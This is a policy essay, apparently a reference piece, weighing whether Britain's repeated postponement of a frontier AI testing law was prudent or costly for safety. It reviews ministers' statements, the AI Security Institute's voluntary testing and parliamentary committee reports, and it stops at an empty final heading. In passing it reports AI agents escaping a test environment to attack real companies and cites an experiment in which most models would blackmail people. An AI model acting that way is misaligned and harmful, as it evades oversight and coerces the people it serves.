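# Was postponing Britain's frontier AI law prudent or costly for safety?

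## What was promised, what was postponed and how to judge it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models available or in development at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models, and no British law sets out how they must test a model or when they must hold one back. The Labour Party promised binding rules for these companies before it won the general election of July 2024. Ministers then put the law off five times, under two prime ministers, and by 4 December 2026 they had introduced no bill. Some observers see the delay as sensible caution about a technology that changes every few months, while others think it left the country exposed. The argument is hard to settle, partly because the government never published a text, so each side can assume a version of the law that supports its case.

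### The promise

Labour made its commitment in its manifesto, published on 13 June 2024, according to Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024). In the chapter on growth, the Labour Party's *Kickstart economic growth*, a paragraph about regulators who cannot keep up with new technologies includes the party's promise to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence, the party pledged to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and ministers have acted on that second pledge. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as minister for AI, took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

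On 17 July 2024 the King read the new government's legislative programme to Parliament. The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names planned bills on planning and employment in square brackets after the measures they would carry, but it names no bill after the sentence on AI. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to "place requirements on those working to develop ...". Leonard, in *King's Speech promises regulation of 'the most powerful AI technologies'*, pointed out at the time that this stopped short of announcing a bill. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls the wording somewhat more tentative than the manifesto's. That seems fair, since the manifesto had promised to introduce regulation and the speech promised only to seek appropriate legislation.

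Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had already made a case for future targeted, binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, but it set no date for them. By the summer of 2024, Labour and the Conservatives differed more about when to legislate than about whether to.

### What already applied to AI

Britain regulates AI mostly by regulating the people who use it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a strategy that had taken shape by 2022, in which ministers directed existing regulators to govern the use of AI with a light touch and left the underlying technology alone. In the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025), Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, says there are 90 of these regulators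 and that the arrangement was only ever a stop-gap before new measures.

Among the existing regulators, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, the Information Commissioner's Office oversees data protection, the Equality and Human Rights Commission handles discrimination, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises banks and insurers. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that, on that basis, the technology department insisted in December 2025 that AI was already regulated. The same article reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, was worried about teenagers and chatbots, and that her concern led to a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act. In Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* in spring 2026, a peer with his own AI bill complained that some sectors have no regulator and that the equality commission's budget had been frozen for more than a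 decade.

Even without the problems of money and gaps, this approach would have a built-in limit. A bank that lets a model refuse loans is accountable to the Financial Conduct Authority for the refusals, but the company that trained the model is not accountable to any British regulator for whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen or whether it stays within the limits its operators set.

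The Sunak government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. Narayan says it has over a hundred technical experts. It is large for a body of its kind. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

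AISI's access rests on voluntary commitments, public promises that no British court or regulator can enforce as such. Leading developers made them around the summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the 2024 election, described the result as oversight and testing of next-generation systems before their public use. In outline, a developer gives AISI's staff access to a model, and they test it for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then tell the developer what they found. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. It can also decline to take part, as Anthropic did in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the legal-news site Mondaq.

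### The narrow bill

The law Labour first planned would have turned some of these promises into duties. Its outline has to come from speeches and press reports. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* found nothing about the law's content in the King's Speech or its accompanying briefing notes.

Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, had outlined fairly demanding rules while in opposition. Companies would have had to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, submit to safety tests under independent oversight and protect their information. By February 2024, according to Bird & Bird, he was talking about a statutory code that would require companies to share their test data. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* describes a similar position at the election, under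 which Labour would leave the voluntary codes in place, make sure that companies followed them and require frontier developers to release safety data.

The plan became smaller once Labour was in office. Tech Monitor reports that Kyle told the Financial Times' Future of AI summit that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed legal force for the leading developers, and that AISI would become an arm's-length body, independent of his department. It also reports his promise to legislate the following year. Makaryan (2024), in *Policy Highlights, Week of November 4, 2025* (the title misprints the year), dates the pledge to the week of the American presidential election. Kyle also assured technology firms that they would not face a "Christmas tree bill", to which everybody adds a favourite cause; Computing describes a law confined to the most advanced models and to two purposes.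 Later in November the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the Lords that the legislation would build on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments and strengthen AISI's role, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

In early December, Kyle told MPs that developers would face no stricter conditions on safety testing under the law than under the voluntary framework (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). If he meant it, the bill would have affected testing only by making existing promises enforceable.

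Accounts differ even on the central duty. In February 2024 Kyle proposed that companies share test data, which means that they run their own tests and pass on the results. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* describes a stronger demand, that companies provide the models themselves to AISI. The Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* summarises the government's reply to a Commons committee report on AI governance. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation but said that a statutory footing for AISI would strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration" with developers. A statutory footing means only that an Act of Parliament lays down a body's existence and functions, and it need not include the power to compel anybody.

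Much else remained undecided. Akin Gump noted in 2024 that Labour had not confirmed which companies it had in mind. Ministers never settled the penalties or published a threshold, whether based on compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) or on what a model can do. A duty to submit models before release would also miss the months a company might spend using a model internally first, and no published plan dealt with internal use. It is unknown whether AISI or a minister could have blocked a release after a bad test result. That is probably the largest gap, because without that power the developer would still make the final decision, much as it does under the voluntary system.

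### The postponements

1. The end of 2024. Ministers missed the first date, which City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* gives as before Christmas. Kyle had by then already moved the bill to 2025. The nearest thing to a reported reason is Computing's remark that fear of a backlash from the new American administration had delayed the bill repeatedly.

2. February 2025. Unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer in order to stay close to the Trump administration. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note of 6 March, repeats the summer date and adds "if at all".

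3. June 2025. Ministers dropped the narrow bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in a later session, reported to take in copyright as well as safety. The Lords and Commons had just fought a long battle over AI and copyright during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

4. 13 May 2026. The King's Speech for the new session contained no AI bill. Jones found digital policy spread across many other bills, on subjects from cybersecurity to facial recognition. An author in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had already blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of progress five months earlier.

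5. Since July 2026. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister that month, introduced no frontier AI bill either; his government chose to add provisions on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Narayan said in October that ministers would legislate "wherever necessary". He also recalled that early factory laws achieved little until Britain created an inspectorate in 1833, and argued that no country can deal with AI alone.

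The explanations differ in quality. The one for the February 2025 delay seems to rest on a single Guardian report citing anonymous insiders. Lewis Silkin and TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* both credit the Guardian, and City AM's "three labour sources" look like the same people. The report is plausible, since the American vice-president had attacked European over-regulation in Paris that month, but it is weaker evidence than a minister stating a reason. The explanation for the first delay is weaker still. The June 2025 change at least came with an account of what ministers wanted in place of the narrow bill, although the comprehensive version never appeared either.

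The most recent official statement of policy, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), commits the government to passing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but still names no frontier AI bill. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. The statement sets out four guardrails for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. They include openness from developers towards governments and checks by independent experts, which is close to what the narrow bill was for. But Burnham is seeking them through an international agreement and has asked the companies to cooperate in the meantime. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, a round-up of 2 December, mentions no frontier AI bill either.

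### How to judge a postponement

Each postponement needs two verdicts, one on whether ministers chose well given what they knew at the time and one on what their choice led to. The two can conflict. A householder who cancels the fire insurance and has no fire was lucky rather than wise, and a sensible decision can still turn out badly.

There was much that ministers could not know in late 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, written while officials were drafting the bill, says that experts did not agree on which risks were most pressing and that nobody knew what future systems would be able to do or how best to test them. By September 2026, Mondaq had reported that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked real companies, and that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. These events count against a decision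 made in December 2024 only to the extent that somebody could have foreseen them. Burnham's ministers, however, had all of this information when they made their decision in the autumn of 2026.

The usual defence of waiting is option value, the gain from keeping a decision open until more is known. This is a good argument when the new knowledge could change the law and ministers use the time to gather it. The missing consultation counts against them on the second condition, because a government that delays in order to learn would normally consult. Ministers told the Commons committee that they would publish a consultation shortly, but the peer in Computer Weekly was still waiting for it in spring 2026.

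Judging whether delay was costly for safety means estimating what would probably have happened had Parliament passed a law that Britain could plausibly have had. The fair comparison is the narrow bill, perhaps with a few amendments and with delegated powers, which let ministers tighten the detail later without a new Act. Labour had won by a landslide, so it could very likely have passed such a bill if it had made time for it in Parliament. A statute with tough penalties and a power to stop dangerous releases is a poor comparison, because Kyle had told MPs that the conditions on testing would be no stricter than the voluntary ones. A sprawling code on the European model is an equally poor comparison, so its faults do not help the case for delay.

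Several short delays can also add up to a long one that nobody chose. In February 2025 a minister could believe that waiting would delay the bill by only a few months, and that decision should be judged as a delay of that length. By May 2026 ministers had missed every date they had set, and leaving the bill out of that month's King's Speech meant waiting for the next King's Speech, which Mondaq expected in late 2027 at the earliest.

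## The case for waiting

Most people who have defended delaying a frontier AI law did not oppose the law outright. They disagreed about which parts could wait and for how long. Some of their arguments justify a delay of a few months in late 2024 but offer little support for still waiting in late 2026.

### Who wanted to wait, and for how long

Peter Kyle and Lord Vallance, who spoke for the government on AI in 2024, wanted a law. On 26 July 2024 Kyle said the government remained committed to AI legislation as a way to realise the technology's benefits. *The stakes are too high* (2025), an opinion article in PoliticsHome, quotes this remark and urges Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, to keep the promise. When Kyle and Vallance urged restraint, they were talking about what the bill should contain. The bill was to cover a few companies and build on promises those companies had already made. Their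 argument for a small bill is only indirectly an argument for delaying it.

The Tony Blair Institute published a much fuller version of the case on 12 September 2024, in a joint paper with academics from Oxford and Cambridge. Staff of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI contributed, so the paper gives some idea of what the industry would accept, although the institute noted that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. The institute advised ministers not to rush the drafting and suggested introducing the bill in early 2025, around the AI summit in Paris, after the American election and before the EU finished the code of practice for its AI Act that April. A separate bill could create a new regulator later, though the institute acknowledged disagreement about that. In the meantime, ministers could hold powers to penalise companies on evidence from AISI. This advice supports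 the first postponement, from late 2024 into 2025, but counts against all the later ones.

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee gave a different kind of warning in early 2024, before the election. According to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*, the committee thought ministers were preoccupied with exaggerated threats to human existence and might miss an "AI goldrush" as a result. It wanted more attention to cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. It also feared that established companies would capture the regulators and that policies based on apocalyptic predictions would shut out open-source and smaller developers. The committee was objecting to policy based on far-fetched fears, which is different from objecting to a law on testing. It had listed cyber attacks as a near-term risk, and by the summer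 of 2026 agents built by frontier companies had carried some out.

The more cautious speakers in the Lords debate of 4 June 2026 on a cross-sector AI bill wanted different things (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, opposed a single AI regulator but favoured quickly passing a short Act requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Lord Young of Acton wanted no new domestic regime and suggested that Britain build a transnational one into trade agreements, starting with the United States. Lord Markham feared that Britain would constrain itself unless every country accepted the same rules.

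Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has treated legislation as a fallback. In a Reuters interview in the summer of 2026, he said that ministers would consider regulation if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In early September the government declined to support a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that could surpass human control. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

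On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He enclosed an article he had published in the Times as a statement of the government's approach to AI regulation, and denied having sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject. A week later he was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that he had said at the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The Reuters interview comes closest to a test for legislating, but it leaves open how anyone would tell that the voluntary arrangements had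 failed, so a minister could apply the test to almost any situation.

### Immature tests and ageing rules

The strongest technical reason for delay in 2024 was that nobody had a settled way to test a frontier model. A legal duty to make a model safe requires some definition of "safe". If two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions, the developer cannot know whether it has complied and a court cannot easily decide. The Tony Blair Institute counted evaluation among the field's open problems. It also judged that the models of the day posed limited risks to cyber, biological and national security, so a restrictive regime was not yet justified on those grounds. It warned that rushed legislation could produce excessive or badly aimed rules.

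Ministers were still making a version of this argument at the end of 2025. In a written answer of 3 December, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan said that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence, but that the government had to take the possibility seriously. AISI's job was to build up the evidence on the risks.

The weakness of testing is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law, but a much poorer reason not to make companies hand over models or disclose their own test results, because neither duty depends on a pass mark. The Blair Institute recognised this and proposed that governments start with procedural duties, such as following emerging good practice on evaluation, and duties to tell governments what a model can and cannot do. As far as outsiders could tell, Kyle's narrow bill took roughly this approach.

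Detailed rules could also go out of date. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 calculations to pick out models for scrutiny, the American executive order of 2023 used 10^26, and a Californian bill of 2024 used a training cost of $100 million. The institute thought all such thresholds were imperfect, because training may become cheaper and a small model built for a harmful purpose can fall below any of them. It concluded that writing a threshold into an Act would be premature.

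But its answer was to keep the thresholds out of the Act and let ministers, regulators and expert bodies set them later. It took the Automated Vehicles Bill as a model for combining clear aims with flexible detail. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026) takes a similar view, calling for "humility and continuous learning" in AI rules. A government can show humility by passing a law that it can easily amend, as well as by passing none. So the worry that rules will become outdated mainly affects what kind of law to pass, rather than whether to pass one, unless the delegated rules would become outdated faster than officials could revise them.

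### Investment and the regulators Britain already has

Ministers have also worried about growth. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, the government described AI as central to improving living standards and said that Britain, having led on safety, should now lead in seizing the opportunities. A minister went further in January 2026, telling lawmakers that the best protection against future harm was for Britain to become a leader in developing and deploying AI, according to MLex's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*. In support of this view, Narayan has said that Britain depends on companies elsewhere because it failed to build the last wave of technology. On this view, a law that drove developers away would harm safety as well as growth, because Britain would have less say over the technology.

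Mark Littlewood, writing as director general of the IEA, a free-market think tank, predicted more generally that Britain would start with balanced rules and then tighten them step by step until they stifled innovation and did little for safety. Lord Young added that compliance costs favour large companies with departments to handle them. The usual example of overreach is the EU, which has had second thoughts about its own law. Jules Polonetsky, a privacy specialist speaking about India, said in Business Standard's *It will be reasonable to go slow on AI regulations* that those who moved fast and hard, including the EU, now feel they have overshot.

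These objections are stronger against a broad code than against the narrow bill. The bill's testing conditions were to be no stricter than the voluntary ones, so a developer already cooperating with AISI would have had few extra costs. Young's point about small companies is much weaker if the law covers only the largest, and the Blair Institute wanted to exempt developers with few resources at first. British industrial electricity costs three times as much as American, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which probably deters investment in data centres more than a duty to share test results would. Littlewood's worry is harder to dismiss, because investors can infer little from a mild first Act about the amendments that may follow.

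Growth can also be a reason to regulate. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain would benefit from AI's opportunities only if people trusted and adopted it, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The Blair Institute also thought well-designed regulation could speed up adoption.

In 2026 ministers most often argued that Britain's existing regulators could deal with AI where people use it. On 20 May 2026 Narayan named three strands of government policy: expertise in AISI, a British industry of companies that check AI systems, and robust regulation at the point of use (Westminster Brief). When an MP objected that voluntary commitments were not enough, Narayan pointed to rules on the use of AI and to new powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots within its requirements on illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions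 Debate*, 2026). Ministers were willing to legislate against particular harms. In December 2025 Narayan had described a new offence covering AI models optimised for child sexual abuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, defending the government's approach in the June debate, said AI has so many applications that most systems should be regulated at the point of use, by people who understand the sector. In January 2026 the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for safe innovation with AI. When Lord Harper asked her why Labour had changed its mind since 2024, she repeated that regulators know their sectors and said that laws such as the Online Safety Act already apply to AI. That is a reason to leave a bank's use of AI to the financial regulator, but it does not explain the change of policy, since regulators knew their sectors just as well when Labour promised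 a law for developers. Lord Holmes of Richmond, who had called the debate, asked what happens where no competent regulator exists, and Lloyd replied that consistency is not always the first priority.

In the autumn Narayan went further and said that existing law had in effect already banned superintelligence in Britain, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there and the country lacks the power and data centres to build one. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is very different from a prohibition. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading case. In the closest one, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Even if Narayan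 were right about copyright, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain, but British users and hospitals are exposed mainly to models trained in the United States.

### What AISI learns by cooperation, and how far a British law would reach

Developers may speak more freely to AISI's staff about unfixed weaknesses because AISI cannot punish them. If the same officials could impose a fine, a company's lawyers would want to check every disclosure first. The Tony Blair Institute advised against making AISI a regulator because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

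The government can point to results. Baroness Lloyd said in June that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, said in the same debate that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Lord Young thought this episode showed that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. Narayan told Reuters that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

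A law could have kept this arrangement, however, by having AISI do the testing and another body do the enforcement. The Blair Institute proposed something close to this, with AISI as an independent technical body and ministers in charge of penalties. Lord Tarassenko, who admires AISI, drafted a bill to put it on a statutory footing because a future government could otherwise close it overnight. The cooperation argument is therefore a good reason to keep AISI out of enforcement, but it supports delay only if companies would have stopped cooperating with AISI because another body had enforcement powers.

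Ministers also doubt how much a British law could achieve alone. The Blair Institute warned that measures which only slow or restrict a model's use within Britain do little for safety when most development happens abroad. It expected fines to have limited effect and thought Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide without help from other governments. In October 2026 Narayan similarly argued that developers now distribute capable models openly and that no country can isolate itself from them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that the "kill switch" the government has rejected, a power to shut down a model in an emergency, would need international agreement to be effective. American opposition could add to the disadvantages of acting alone.

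This problem affects a duty to disclose less than a power to block. AISI passes its findings to the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, as Lloyd told the Lords. Both can use findings about a dangerous model to prepare hospitals and power companies, even if the developer releases it.

### Option value

Several of these arguments share a structure that economists have studied since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when the value of the wild land is still uncertain. Development is hard to undo, while preservation leaves both choices open. They showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should therefore demand a higher return before developing. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 textbook.

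Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will be worth either 150 or 50, with equal probability. If the company builds today, its expected profit is zero, because the factory's average value is also 100. If it can wait a year and find out the factory's value first, it builds only in the good case and makes 50 half the time. Its expected profit is then 25 (ignoring interest), and this gain over building today is the option value of waiting.

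The company gains from waiting only because it learns the factory's value during the year and can still build afterwards. If it learned nothing new, it would gain nothing by waiting. If a rival took the site in the meantime, it would also lose the chance to build there.

The analogy is imperfect for a law, because Parliament can amend or repeal an Act, which makes legislating less final than pouring concrete. Even so, Littlewood's prediction of ever-tighter rules suggests that governments find it easier to add regulation than to remove it. Some harms from AI would also be irreversible, and the usual comparison overlooks them by treating the law as hard to undo and a pause as harmless. If a pause can end in a disaster, acting early may keep options open better than waiting.

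### A simple test

The following test is this reference's own illustration, not a published model. Waiting one year is better than legislating now when

D > p × r × L + K

- D is the gain from a better-designed law, plus the costs of acting early that the country avoids.
- p is the chance of serious harm in the year.
- r is the share of that harm the law would prevent.
- L is the size of the loss if the harm happens.
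- K is the lead time and influence that the country gives up by waiting.

D, L and K can be in any unit, as long as all three use the same one. In this example, D = 2, r = 0.2, L = 100 and K = 0.5. If the yearly chance of serious harm is 5 per cent, the law would prevent an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1. Adding K gives 1.5, which is less than D, so waiting is better. At 15 per cent, the expected loss prevented is 3 and the total is 3.5, so legislating is better. The two options are equal at 7.5 per cent.

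The numbers are invented, but the formula helps to show what each side needs to believe. Anyone who thinks a British law would hardly affect American companies believes that r is small. With r at 0.05, waiting is better until the chance of harm reaches 30 per cent. A defender of the narrow bill can answer that passing so modest a law early would have had few drawbacks, which lowers D as well. Delegated powers lower D further, because ministers who have them do not need to wait to improve the rules. On the other side of the formula, K includes the years that the Blair Institute thought a new regulator would need, and the chance to influence the European code in early 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Narayan said in July 2026 that nations have only a "narrow window" in which to shape AI, which is a reason to think K is large.

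D depends on what the government does with the year. AISI was learning about the models. Westminster Brief reports that a minister in the Lords described its work on tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control. But to improve a law, officials also need to learn which duties companies could meet, what those duties would cost and who should enforce them. When Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked in June 2026 about the promised consultation, Lloyd gave no date. If the lack of that work halves D to 1, legislating is better than waiting once the chance of harm exceeds 2.5 per cent.

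In the same debate, Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative peer, proposed using the time for a commission like the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology in the 1980s, followed by a Green Paper and a White Paper. She opposed hurried legislation but also called the government's inaction "really dangerous". Under her plan, a delay would at least have produced proposals that ministers could turn into a bill, if they kept parliamentary time for it.

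The test also has to be applied again to each postponement. A government can gain from a better design only once, and that gain shrinks as fewer questions remain unanswered, while the country faces the risk every year. By the week of 30 November 2026, ministers were describing a high risk. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports that Narayan was "incredibly worried" about possible extinction, and that Burnham had read MPs a warning from AISI that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Ministers who believe this can still defend waiting if they think a British law would prevent very little of the harm. But more than two years after the manifesto, they would find it much harder to argue that they need another year to design the law.

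## The case that delay was costly

Some critics of the delay wanted the short bill on testing that Peter Kyle had described, others wanted a law covering AI across the whole economy, and a third group wanted Britain to ban superintelligence. Ministers delivered none of these, but the postponed testing bill would have satisfied some critics far more than others.

### Three laws that critics wanted

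The narrow bill was meant to hold nine companies to their November 2023 promise to submit frontier models for government testing. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, argued for it in March 2025. She had understood the previous autumn that it was coming soon. According to TechRepublic, she said her committee had asked Lord Vallance whether the bill was missing because JD Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach.

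Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, went further in the PoliticsHome article that urged Liz Kendall to revive the bill. She proposed giving AISI both a statutory footing and regulatory powers over the most advanced models. Her main concern was loss of control, where an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they fail to notice or cannot promptly stop it. She cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models, including the company's own, would blackmail people.

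Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had broader aims. Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and brought it back in March 2025. The bill would create an authority to find gaps between existing regulators and make those regulators work together. Clement-Jones introduced a bill in 2024 on the algorithms that public bodies use to make decisions about people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, wanted AISI's testing to be part of a wider system of regulators with legal powers.

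Andrea Miotti, chief executive of ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, said in September 2025 that "every delay puts us all at risk", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. More than 70 MPs and peers have backed a ban, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. City AM also cites YouGov polling in which 96 per cent of people wanted audits of powerful systems and 90 per cent wanted companies to need approval before training frontier models. However, people agree to safeguards more readily when nobody mentions the drawbacks, and public support for a law is weak evidence that its absence made anybody less safe.

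Onwurah therefore lost a testing duty that might have applied from 2026. Holmes and Clement-Jones lost less, because the narrow bill would have done nothing about a council that uses a faulty algorithm. The promise in June 2025 of a more comprehensive bill briefly moved policy in their direction. Kyle had never proposed the ban ControlAI wanted, but the delay still deprived ControlAI's supporters of a chance to press for a debate on superintelligence, because MPs can try to amend a government bill.

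### The human rights committee's general law

Two parliamentary committees argued for legislation in autumn 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee of MPs and peers had spent over a year examining whether existing law protects people's rights when organisations use AI.

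The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main complaint was that the law places responsibility on the wrong people. An employer who uses software to select workers for disciplinary action may have to answer for the results, while the software's designer can pass on its liability by contract. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that regulators have no power to test systems before release or block their release. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists some of the legal gaps the committee found. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, the Equality Act may not reach a developer that sells to other businesses, and strict liability for defective products covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

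Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee made 20 formal recommendations. It wanted an AI Bill that would sort systems by risk, require prior approval for those that threaten human rights and place due diligence duties on everyone in the supply chain. A new independent body would keep a public record of incidents, enforce codes of practice and punish companies that broke them. The bill would also ban some practices, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions. The ban would extend to very powerful systems that could escape human control, which brought the committee close to ControlAI's position.

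Most of this has little to do with the narrow bill. The committee's examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places, and a duty to let AISI test frontier models would have prevented none of them. The report is good evidence of gaps in British AI law, but much weaker evidence that postponing Kyle's bill harmed anybody. Its most relevant finding for that bill is that AISI cannot demand access to a model before or after deployment.

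Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object on practical grounds that a single regulator for every sector could lack the specialist knowledge that healthcare or legal services require, and that an Act would take too long to deal with immediate risks. The second objection applies to any law, and by 2026 it was also a reason to regret that nobody had started earlier.

The government had two months to reply. On 17 November, three days after the deadline, Ludlam and colleagues still described the reply as expected. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, accused ministers of lacking urgency. He said that in such a fast-moving sector, a government that waits and sees will notice growing risks late instead of building the capacity to deal with them (TRT Haber, *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, in Turkish).

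### The business committee's ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked much more closely at frontier developers. Seven of its eleven members are Labour, so its criticism is hard to dismiss as coming from the opposition. Its chair, Liam Byrne, had already told the companies that British policy was "not yet fit for the future", according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

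On 13 October the committee heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that the companies disagreed about which rules were necessary, and that officials admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. They admitted this more than two years after the King's Speech of 2024, which makes it hard to describe the delay as a plan.

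The Society for Computers and Law gives a fuller account of the evidence. The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that can discourage staff from speaking up. The developers said they would not release unsafe models, but MPs found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its model meets it. Independent evaluators have no guaranteed access, and nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely.

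The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, begins with the economic benefits. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, provided that people trust it enough to use it. That figure uses the top of the OECD's range, and the bottom gives roughly £120 billion. Both figures estimate the value of AI as a whole, so neither measures what the missing law has cost.

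The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It thought no single measure would be enough, and proposed a duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention. A new regulator could demand independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or ban deployment and suspend services. Developers would need to get a system reassessed after any material change to its capabilities, safeguards or use.

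Under the committee's plan, this regulator would be separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or any action when AISI and the developer disagree about the model's safety. It also wanted to protect the cooperation and recruitment that AISI depends on.

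The separation only partly answers the fear that companies would stop confiding in a body that could fine them, because a company may be just as guarded with AISI's scientists if it expects their findings to reach the regulator. The committee also accepted that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator would struggle to pause training in California, though it could suspend a service in Britain.

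The government's formal reply to the committee would normally be due in January 2027. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he was creating a Cabinet committee on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He also wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, WSOC-TV reports. The proposal partly meets the committee's request for objectives for Britain's G20 presidency, but the committee had also said that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

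### How many gaps the narrow bill would have touched

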